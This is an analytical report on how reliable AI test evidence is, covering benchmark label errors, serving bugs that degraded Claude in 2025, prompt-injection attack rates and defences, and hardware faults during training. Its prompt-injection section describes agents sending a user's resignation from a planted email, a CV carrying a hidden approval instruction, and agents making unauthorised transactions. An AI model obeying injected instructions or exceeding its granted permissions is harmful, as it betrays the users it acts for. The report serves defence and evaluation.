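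Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on the photographs whose labels the workers had corrected, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first with the wrong labels to 29th with the right ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks are better at learning the annotators' systematic mistakes and so score higher by repeating them.

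The method may explain part of this reversal. The suggested labels for ImageNet came from ResNet-50, a close relative of ResNet-18, and a photograph entered this group only if the workers agreed with the suggestion. That gave an advantage to networks that make similar predictions to ResNet-50, which rose to second place. The stable overall ranking also gives limited assurance about safety, because a buyer can correctly pick the best of 34 networks and still have the wrong failure rate for it.

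Confident learning is weakest against systematic errors, since its model learns from the labels it is meant to check. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) measures the problem in a collection of scanned documents, whose labels came from tags that non-specialists had applied to litigation papers. Confident learning estimated an error rate of 2% to 6% in the test set. Seven annotators spent about two years on the review and found a wrong or doubtful label on 11.8% of the pages. Confident learning had caught at most 23% of the wrong labels.

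### The benchmarks of 2026

Tests for today's most capable models rarely involve identifying what a photograph shows, but their equivalents of labels can also be wrong. In SWE-bench, the equivalent is a set of automatic checks that test whether a model has repaired a fault in real software. In FrontierMath, it is an expert's answer to a hard mathematical problem, which the model's answer must match.

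OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty problems from the original SWE-bench. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reported that at least 59.4% of 138 re-examined problems had serious flaws in their checks or descriptions. In one, the checks required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description never mentions, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail because it chose a different name.

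The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems that OpenAI chose because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 attempts, not to the whole benchmark. Choosing problems this way favours those with faulty checks, because even a good model keeps failing them. If a test of 1,000 questions has 30 wrong answers in its key, a model that answers 95% of the other 970 correctly fails about 49 of them, plus nearly all of the 30, so wrong answers in the key account for almost 40% of its recorded failures. For a model that answers 99% of the 970 correctly, the share is about 75%, although the key is still wrong for only 3% of the questions.

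*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that earlier models had got wrong. For the five most accurate models, between 42% and 48% of the recorded errors were on photographs that reviewers or automated judges had flagged as mislabelled.

Engineers found faults in 82 of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems they re-examined (59.4%), or about 16% of all 500. That is a minimum, because they did not re-examine the other 362. o3 solved those consistently, so the checks for those problems probably do not reject every correct repair, but some may accept incorrect ones.

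OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter checked all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Investigator agents and a researcher then judged 200 of these to be broken, while panels of five engineers per task put the number at 249. The estimate of about 30% therefore applies to the whole public set, though it would be higher if the filter missed any broken tasks. The independent audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found a lower share, 15–24%, to be unsolvable. The difference between the two estimates may be smaller than it looks, because OpenAI's total also includes tasks that are too easy to pass.

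Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted all 350 original problems in FrontierMath, a maths benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, it fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, which together make up 42% of the original set (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). Every model scored higher on the corrected version, and the rankings stayed similar (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

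| Benchmark | Problems that people reviewed | Judged faulty | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 286 that a filter flagged | 200 or 249 | 27% or 34% |
| FrontierMath | Not stated | 147 | 42% |

None of these is a safety test like the camera trial, but OpenAI says that such results inform its decisions about deployment and safety. The dangerous error here can be the opposite of the one in the camera trial. If the safety claim is that a model cannot yet do some hazardous task, a check that rejects correct solutions hides the ability. The dangerous error is the same as in the camera trial when the claim is that the model's repairs are safe to install, because a check that accepts a bad repair hides a failure.

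Audits are much better at finding labels that mark correct answers wrong than labels that mark wrong answers correct, because reviewers usually start from the questions that models got wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic language model, collected every test item that at least one strong model had answered incorrectly, and removed 5.3% of 69,168 items. This method misses an item with a wrong answer in the key if all the models gave that same wrong answer.

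The review of SWE-bench Pro looked for checks that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, against 4.1% in the agents' review, so even careful reviewers disagreed by a factor of two about how many failures the checks could hide. The best model passes 80.3% of the tasks, but at most 72.6% are sound, even on the lower count of broken ones. At least 7.7% of the tasks must therefore be broken ones that the model passed. It may have passed them because the checks were lenient, because it guessed what they tested for, or because it had seen the solutions in training.

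### Adding label errors to the bound

A developer who cannot remove every label error can still allow for them. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, show how to do this with a short derivation. Write F for a real failure, R for a failure that the test records, and L for a label error. Every real failure is either recorded or unrecorded, so

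P(F) = P(F and R) + P(F and not R)

The first term cannot be larger than P(R), the rate of recorded failures. A real failure goes unrecorded only if the label is wrong, so the second term cannot be larger than P(L). Therefore

P(F) ≤ P(R) + P(L)

The true failure rate is at most the recorded failure rate plus the label error rate. This holds if the scoring software records every failure on a correctly labelled image and the test images represent the operating conditions.

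Suppose the camera's manufacturer tests the network on 10,000 independent frames from ordinary factory footage, and it never outputs "clear" on a frame that the annotators labelled "person". If the labels are right, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of frames are misses. But if 0.5% of the labels are wrong, that is about 50 frames, and all of them could show a worker whom both the annotator and the network overlooked. The upper bound then rises to 0.03% + 0.5% = 0.53%, almost eighteen times as high. More testing with labels of the same quality would hardly lower it.

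This is a worst case. The real number of hidden misses is probably between 0.015 and 50, and nobody can say where in that range without looking at the frames again. If the network's misses had nothing to do with the annotators' mistakes, a miss rate of 0.03% would put an average of 0.015 misses among the 50 frames, and the correction would hardly matter. But Kläs and colleagues reject that assumption, because images that are difficult to label are usually difficult for the network as well.

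The correction can decide whether a system passes. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a car that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. In a test of 100,000 stop sign images, its network must miss fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, it must miss fewer than 64. If 0.2% are wrong, even a perfect score is not enough. If 3.3% are wrong, the average in the older test sets, the method cannot support a failure rate below 3.3%.

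The label error rate is an estimate. If the manufacturer has 1,000 labels checked again and finds five errors, the observed rate is 0.5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is about 1.05%. The supported figure for the camera then rises from 0.53% to about 1.08%. Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence in their sum is only guaranteed to be at least 90%.

The denominator of each rate also matters. If only 500 of the 10,000 frames show a person, then 50 hidden misses are 0.5% of all frames but 10% of the frames with people. The manufacturer's claim was about people entering the danger zone, so the relevant figure is 10%. For the same reason, the 0.1% in the stop-sign example has to be the share of real stop signs that annotators failed to label. If the developer picks the test images by their labels, the test will not include those signs.

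The manufacturer can lower the bound by improving the labels, and it doesn't have to check them all. An uncounted miss can occur only in a frame that both the label and the network marked "clear". A pressure mat that recorded when someone was standing inside the line would help find many of these misses. The mat would also make mistakes, but probably not because a worker was hard to see.

### Labels for a driverless train

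The train that Schnitzer and colleagues describe comes from a German research project on driverless regional trains. Its track detector classifies each pixel of a camera image as track or not, so every training image needs a label for every pixel. European law requires data to be error-free only as far as possible, so the developer has to argue that the labels are good enough. Schnitzer and colleagues propose a three-part argument for this.

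Annotators need written guidelines and must pass a test on them, and someone else should review their work. The guidelines have to define "track", because one annotator might mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track bed.

A human inspector then reviews more than a preset percentage of the labels. To measure the effect of label errors, the developer trains the same kind of network twice, once on accurate labels and once on labels with deliberate mistakes, and tests both on accurately labelled images. The difference in performance must stay below a set limit. Finally, the developer uses confident learning to flag images that may be mislabelled, and either removes them or has an annotator correct their labels.

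Schnitzer and colleagues do not set values for x and the other limits because these depend on the application, and they do not claim that this evidence is sufficient. They also say the method does not estimate the probability of harm. The argument covers much more than a single accuracy score would, but each of its checks leaves something out.

The requirement for human review sets the percentage of labels the inspector must check, but not how many errors are acceptable. It should also set a number of labels rather than a percentage, because the upper bound on the error rate depends on how many the inspector reviews. If the inspector reviews 5% of 100,000 labelled images and finds no errors, the upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. If they review 5% of 1,000 images and find none, it is 3/50, or 6%. Even the larger sample can easily miss errors in rare scenes. If the 100,000 images include ten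 of snow-covered points, all wrongly labelled, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten is in the sample.

The experiment with deliberate mistakes covers only the kinds of mistake the developer thought of. It also concerns training, and it assumes that the test images are labelled accurately, which is in doubt when the developer wants to quote a failure rate. The results for the scanned documents suggest that confident learning would miss most errors that the annotators made consistently.

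If the guidelines tell annotators to leave out rails under snow, an inspector who follows the same guidelines will approve labels that omit those rails, so reviewing all the images would be no better at exposing the mistake than reviewing 5% of them. A surveyor's map of the rails would have a better chance of exposing it, because the surveyor did not use the guidelines.

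## Software faults and vulnerabilities around a model

Even if every label is right, a test measures a model together with the software that runs it. A language model such as Anthropic's Claude is stored as a large file of numbers. Other programs send a user's question to a server, carry out the model's arithmetic on the server's chips, and use the resulting probabilities to pick each piece of the answer. A mistake in any of these programs can change the answers even though the file stays the same. Three such mistakes affected Claude in August and September 2025.

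### Three faults behind Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google and aims for equally good answers on all of them. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains why some users got worse answers that summer.

On 5 August, routing software began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic had configured these servers for a version of the model it was preparing, which could take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. The misrouted requests got worse answers, for reasons the postmortem does not give. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic shared traffic among its servers unintentionally misrouted more short requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

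The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages tended to go there too. As a result, some people were affected much more than the average user that month. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted.

On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use Google chips. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and these servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with obvious syntax errors.

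A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the Google chips sometimes dropped the most probable token when the software should always have chosen it. The model calculated its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler carried out some steps in 32 bits to save time. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could disappear from the candidates. The engineers added a workaround.

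On 26 August 2025 they released a rewrite that fixed the disagreement, and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut was meant to be inaccurate only about the least probable tokens, but it sometimes returned completely wrong results and lost the most probable one. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together). It also depended on which operations ran just before or after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same question could get a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

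Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected that it affected some requests to Opus 3 and Sonnet 4. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too.

### Why the tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group of users first. These checks did not reveal the problem. Anthropic says this was partly because the evaluations were too noisy, and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token does not always make the final answer wrong.

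Sampling noise can hide a routing fault in a test score. A score of 90% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server, the score falls by at most 0.8 points, even if all eight answers are wrong. At the peak of 16%, the wrong servers would handle 160 questions, but if they made only one in ten of those answers wrong, the score would fall by 1.6 points. An evaluation that does not go through the production routing software cannot detect a routing fault at all.

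Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and opened an investigation only late in the month. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Anthropic later thanked users in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), for detailed reports that helped it isolate the bugs.

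Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the wrong setting and replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which is slightly slower. It also added a check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations and promised to run evaluations continuously on the servers that customers use. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who remarked on "the apparent absence of unit tests", small automatic checks on single pieces of code. His criticism is fair for the shortcut, because a program could compare the shortcut's output with the exact answer without querying Claude. But a unit test might also have missed a bug that appears or disappears depending on the surrounding operations.

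### Test results belong to a configuration

Suppose a hospital had tested Sonnet 4 in July 2025 and approved it for summarising referral letters. On 31 August the model had the same name and the same weights, but for an hour about one request in six ran on a configuration the hospital had never tested. If the hospital had bought access through Google's cloud service instead of directly from Anthropic, the routing fault would have affected fewer than 1 in 250,000 requests. The July result was evidence about the July configuration, and the hospital could not tell from the model's name whether it was still using that configuration.

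The postmortem covers answer quality and reports no injuries. But a safety evaluation depends on the same servers, and a fault that drops the most probable token could remove the word "not" from a warning.

A model's test score can depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes the organisation ARC Prize, which found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with one harness and 99% with another. Testers also make configuration mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the model, appeared on 3 September with health scores that OpenAI revised on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

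A customer who asks for one model may get an answer from another. Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 5 pass some requests to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the two models together score slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some measures of whether the model behaves as intended. Anthropic still judges the combination safer because the older model is less capable of doing harm.

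A buyer can repeat its tests whenever it learns of a change, but the provider controls the servers and may change them without telling anyone. The hospital, for example, could not have seen the traffic change of 29 August.

### When a model obeys what it reads

Unlike the faults of 2025, which were accidents that Anthropic could repair, prompt injection is a weakness that remains even when all the software works as designed. It occurs when a model follows an instruction in text that it should treat only as data. The danger is greatest with agents, systems in which a model uses tools to act for someone, for example by sending email or buying things.

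OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attack that the company's testing system found. The attack began with a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

Many security engineers compare this weakness with SQL injection, which they have known about for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly built website inserts a visitor's text directly into an SQL command, so a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

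In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because language models have no cure like the one for SQL injection. In his example, a recruiter's system tells a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the CV as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for commands, and predicts the next token from the whole sequence.

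Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize the recruiter's instruction, or filter out suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model can still confuse data with instructions. The two are also hard to define separately, because users often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as the steps in a recipe or a request in a manager's email.

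David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. He thinks it very possible that developers will never be able to fully prevent prompt injection as they can SQL injection, and he tells organisations to treat it as a residual risk. His argument is about the design of current models, so it does not rule out a future design that separates commands from data.

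OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that its nature makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests as "meaningful risk rather than a solved problem". By July 2026, results had improved enough that The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

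### Attack success rates in 2026

Both companies report results from a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, which built it with British and American government institutes and several model developers. Competition participants looked for hidden instructions that would make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or deleting files. The benchmark measures how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in a given number of attempts.

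| Model | Source | Attacks in the test | Success in 1 attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1,130 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | 1,130 | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 1,810 | not stated | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 1,810 | not stated | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice, with different rates, because the two companies used different sets of attacks, so the 8.5% for Astra and the 2.0% for Opus 5 are not directly comparable. Relative to Sol, Opus 5 let through about a tenth as many attacks and Astra about a third, which suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant. This comparison is also rough, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 without additional safeguards, while OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards.

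Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every reported prompt injection test, but is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the cheaper Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in tasks where the model operates a computer through its graphical interface.

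The setting made an even larger difference for an earlier model. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model used a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### From one attempt to many

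An attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a success rate of 1% per attempt, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 87% after 200, and it passes 95% at the 299th attempt. A defence that stops 99% of attacks therefore offers little protection against someone who can make hundreds of independent attempts unnoticed.

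Real attempts are not independent, however, and the published rates show how inaccurate the formula can be. The next table also includes rates for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success in 1 attempt | Attempts allowed | Chance if attempts were independent | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
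| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 on graphical computer tasks, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. When the model reasoned before acting, 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. If these successes had been independent of the scenario, they would have affected about nine of the 14, but all 15 were in the same one. The success rate was 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. Successes were less concentrated in the coding tests, where 0.56% of attempts succeeded. They affected 13 of the 40 scenarios, compared with about 27 if they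 had been independent.

In the extreme case, a 1% success rate could mean that attempts always succeed on 1% of systems and never on the other 99%. Repeating the attempt on one system would then leave the risk at 1%.

The formula can also underestimate the risk, because an attacker who sees how an agent responded can change the next attempt, so the tenth may be more likely to succeed than the first. Anthropic's automated attacker learned during training, but for the coding tests it trained on earlier models. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might have done better. On the other hand, the attacker trained on the same scenarios that Anthropic used for the test. Real attackers rarely know the target system so well, and repeated failures may get them detected.

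Attackers also do not need to return to the same victim, because one malicious web page can affect many agents. If 10,000 agents read such pages and the average success rate is 1%, the expected number of successful attacks is 100, whether or not the outcomes are independent. The actual number is likely to be close to 100 if they are independent, but if all the agents run the same configuration and read the same page, it could be zero or thousands.

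### How much a zero proves

The Decoder's headline referred to a test of Opus 5 as a browser agent. Professional testers wrote attacks for 129 scenarios, with ten attempts in each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of the attempts succeeded when the model reasoned first, while none succeeded with a set of safeguards that Anthropic calls auto mode.

If the 1,290 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.23%. But successes tend to cluster in particular scenarios, so it is safer to count each scenario as one test. This gives an upper bound of 3/129, or 2.3%, on the share of similar scenarios in which such attackers would succeed at least once in ten attempts. The same attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios without safeguards, so this is a large improvement, but it does not show that the problem is solved.

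Both bounds also assume that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. An attacker, unlike a worn relay in the factory camera's power supply, looks for conditions that the engineers forgot to test. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, reports that auto mode in Claude Code had stopped all 720 attempts in a commissioned test before an independent researcher's targeted attack succeeded roughly 60 to 80% of the time on a small sample. The rule of three would have correctly put the upper bound on the success rate of attacks like those in the test at about 0.4%, but the researcher's attack did not come from that population.

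Auto mode uses one program to inspect incoming text and another to inspect outgoing actions. Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both independently. But placing the checks at different points does not make them independent, because an attack that looks harmless both as text and as a series of actions could pass both through a common cause.

### Limiting the harm

An attack can succeed without doing much damage. The chance of harm is the chance that an attack succeeds multiplied by the chance that a successful attack does harm. Training the model lowers the first chance, and limiting what the system may do lowers the second. David C recommends concentrating on limits enforced by ordinary software outside the model, because in the worst case an attacker gains every power that the developer has given the agent.

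Under a simple rule he passes on from an online discussion, a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An agent that reads email from strangers could then use only the tools its owner would let a stranger use. With this rule in place, the agent in OpenAI's demonstration might still have written the resignation letter, but it could not have sent it.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check that the user is authorised to take each action, and that a person approve every payment, data export and deletion. OpenAI advises people to keep an agent logged out of websites it does not need, and to give it a specific task instead of telling it to read their email and do whatever is necessary. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES, which tracks the flow of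 information to block prompt-injection attacks deterministically.

A limit in software, unlike an instruction to the model, does not depend on the model's judgement. For example, a payment system can refuse every transfer that lacks a signed approval. An example of an instruction is OpenAI's written policy telling its agents when to ask for the user's approval. In workplace tests with deliberately ambiguous tasks, this policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. Neither rate fell to zero, because the model still had to apply the policy correctly.

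Limits make an agent less useful, and some jobs allow few of them. An assistant that answers customers' questions about their accounts has to read messages from strangers, look up private data and send replies. Anthropic considers access to private data especially dangerous when combined with the power to act, and this assistant needs both. Human approval helps only if people read what they approve, and someone who confirms fifty harmless actions a day may not look closely at the next one. David C accepts that a language model may be the wrong tool where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

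The limits on an agent are also software, and they can fail too. The permission check may contain a bug, or an administrator may have given the agent a more powerful login than it needs. A tampered software package or a faulty chip that the check relies on could also undermine it. But a rule that allows payments only to five named suppliers is short enough for an engineer to read in full and test against every kind of request, which nobody can do with a language model.

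## Hardware that computes wrong answers

The chips that ran Claude in August 2025 correctly executed the instructions that a faulty compiler produced. A chip can also compute a wrong number from correct instructions. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the chip signals no error, and the program continues to use the wrong number.

### How a chip gets a multiplication wrong

Intel's Pentium fault of 1993 was a design mistake, so testing one chip could reveal the fault in all of them. Silent data corruption in AI training usually comes from a defect in a single chip, and the chip next to it may work correctly. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) traces such defects to manufacturing flaws that factory tests missed, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear.

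Some defects permanently fix one point in a circuit at 0 or 1. Others slow a signal down, so that it arrives after the chip has read the circuit's output. A slow signal may cause an error only at certain voltages or temperatures, or with certain inputs. The same chip can therefore multiply two numbers correctly when it is cool and incorrectly at full load. The chip doesn't report the error, because it calculates the product once and has no second result to compare it with.

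The size of the error depends on which bit is wrong. Computers store a number such as 0.01 in a kind of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and some for the exponent. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last digit bit changes 0.01 by less than a tenth of a percent. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies 0.01 by 65,536, to about 655.

Error-correcting memory (ECC) protects against some flipped bits by storing a few extra bits with each block of data. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, explain that the most common codes can correct one wrong bit in a block and can detect two but not correct them. Three or more wrong bits may go undetected. The codes also protect only data that is already in memory, so if a chip multiplies 6 by 7 and stores 41, ECC won't detect the error.

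### One fault in 394 years

Two 2021 reports, Meta's *Silent data corruptions at scale* and Google's *Cores that don't count*, describe faulty processors in the companies' data centres. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites both as finding that the errors came from defects in particular devices and appeared only at certain temperatures or levels of use.

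The same problem soon turned up in AI training. Meta published a log covering 54 days of training Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 16,000 graphics cards, the processors that do most AI arithmetic. According to Ma and colleagues, Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in that period to silent data corruption. Google estimated that such corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini.

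Meta's rate is negligible for a single card. Six faults in 16,000 × 54 card-days is one per 144,000 card-days, or one in about 394 years. For a larger job, the expected number of faults, N, is the number of cards times the number of days, divided by 144,000. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one fault is 1 − e^(−N).

| Cards | Time in use | Expected faults | Chance of at least one |
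|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 0.0025 | 0.25% |
| 8 | 1 year | 0.02 | 2% |
| 16,000 | 54 days | 6 | 99.8% |
| 100,000 | 90 days | 62.5 | almost 100% |

The true rate may be higher, because the six faults include only those that interrupted the job and that Meta traced to their cause. A fault that changed a few weights without interrupting the job would not have been counted.

The table also applies the average error rate to every card, although defects occur in individual cards. Suppose instead that one card in 10,000 is defective. A company with a single eight-card server then has a 0.08% chance of having a defective card, while a training run on 16,000 cards has an 80% chance of including at least one. If the company's server did contain a defective card, it would probably produce errors repeatedly, rather than once in 49 years as the average rate implies.

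If the manufacturer of the factory camera ran its 30,000 clean tests on one camera, those tests are evidence about the chip in that camera. The other cameras it sells have the same specified configuration, but one of them may contain a defective chip.

### Fifteen faulty machines

Ma and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that a cloud provider had taken out of service because they failed its tests for silent data corruption. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both.

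Because of rounding, two healthy machines can get slightly different results if they add the same numbers in a different order. Ma and colleagues therefore used a compiler that puts all the instructions in a fixed order, and confirmed that healthy machines then gave identical results. Any difference on a faulty machine had to come from its hardware.

They first compared single operations inside the model. After each one, they replaced the faulty machine's output with the healthy machine's, so that one error could not cause the next. On the worst machine, about 2.9% of the values from one type of operation were wrong. On the least affected machine that showed any errors, the share was about one in 135 trillion. The errors often came in bursts separated by long stretches of correct results. On one machine, the wrong values were at times off by an average of more than 100 times the correct value.

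Three of the fifteen machines made no errors in this test, but all three did in the next one. The constant comparisons probably hid their faults, because they left the chips partly idle. Ma and colleagues saw the same effect on a fourth machine, which rarely made errors during the operation-by-operation test but made them at every step once the comparisons were less frequent.

The second comparison covered whole training steps. In each step, the software calculates a gradient, which sets how much to change every weight in the model. The faulty machines' gradients were close to the correct ones, differing by at most 5.1% of the gradient's size on the worst machine and by 1% or less on nine of the fifteen.

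Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate while training a model from scratch. The loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) was almost the same on all the machines, so an engineer who watched only the loss would have seen nothing wrong. But the weights on the faulty machines moved steadily away from the healthy model's. One machine matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450 and then began to drift. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, although their machines made errors at very different rates, which suggests that a small error is enough to put training on a different path.

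Hardware errors that change the course of training don't always make the model worse. Ma and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral 7B on sets of multiple-choice questions using faulty machines. Most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those trained on the healthy machine, and their answers differed from the healthy models' no more than if the training data had been shuffled differently. But on one machine the loss jumped near the end of training on CosmosQA, and the finished model got every question wrong. That is worse than guessing, so the model had presumably stopped giving usable answers.

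The study included only machines that had failed a provider's tests, so it does not show how common such faults are or what the faults that pass those tests are like. It does show that passing once is not enough, because some of the fifteen machines were healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. A provider can run its full tests only when no customer is using the machine.

### Simulated faults

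Researchers cannot choose where or how often a real machine fails, so in 2026 three teams simulated faults on small language models to find out which errors fade and which do lasting damage.

The damage depended heavily on how often faults occurred. Altenbernd and colleagues flipped single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications while training a model with 60 million parameters. Without faults, its loss after 1,000 steps was 4.30. The loss was still 4.30 with faults in one step in a thousand, but rose to 4.33 with faults in one step in a hundred, 4.77 with faults in one step in ten, and 7.38 with faults in every step. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect.

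Tyagi and colleagues used more realistic errors. They simulated defects in the circuit design of Nvidia's H100 card, recorded more than 6,000 patterns of wrong output, and replayed them in 7,664 training runs. They judged each model by its perplexity, another measure of how badly it predicts text. They counted a change of up to 1% as no change, since runs without faults vary by that much. The next table gives the results for the smaller of their two models in three number formats.

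| Number format | No change | Finished with changed perplexity | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 (16-bit) | 72.3% | 11.0% | 16.7% |
| BF16 (16-bit, wider exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

FP8 may be the best of the three for a safety claim, even though it looks worst for finishing the run. A crash alerts the developer to a problem, whereas a damaged model that finishes training may go into use. A result of "no change" doesn't rule out damage either. Tyagi and colleagues tested some of their larger models on reading and pronouns, and found lower accuracy in models whose perplexity was close to normal.

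The teams disagree about where faults do most harm. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model makes predictions, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient. Altenbernd and colleagues found that faults in the forward pass had little lasting effect, while faults in the backward pass had a much larger one. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found an exception in the forward pass. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words influence the next prediction, barely changed the loss at first but left some of the largest differences at the end. Faults in several other places caused bigger jumps that faded.

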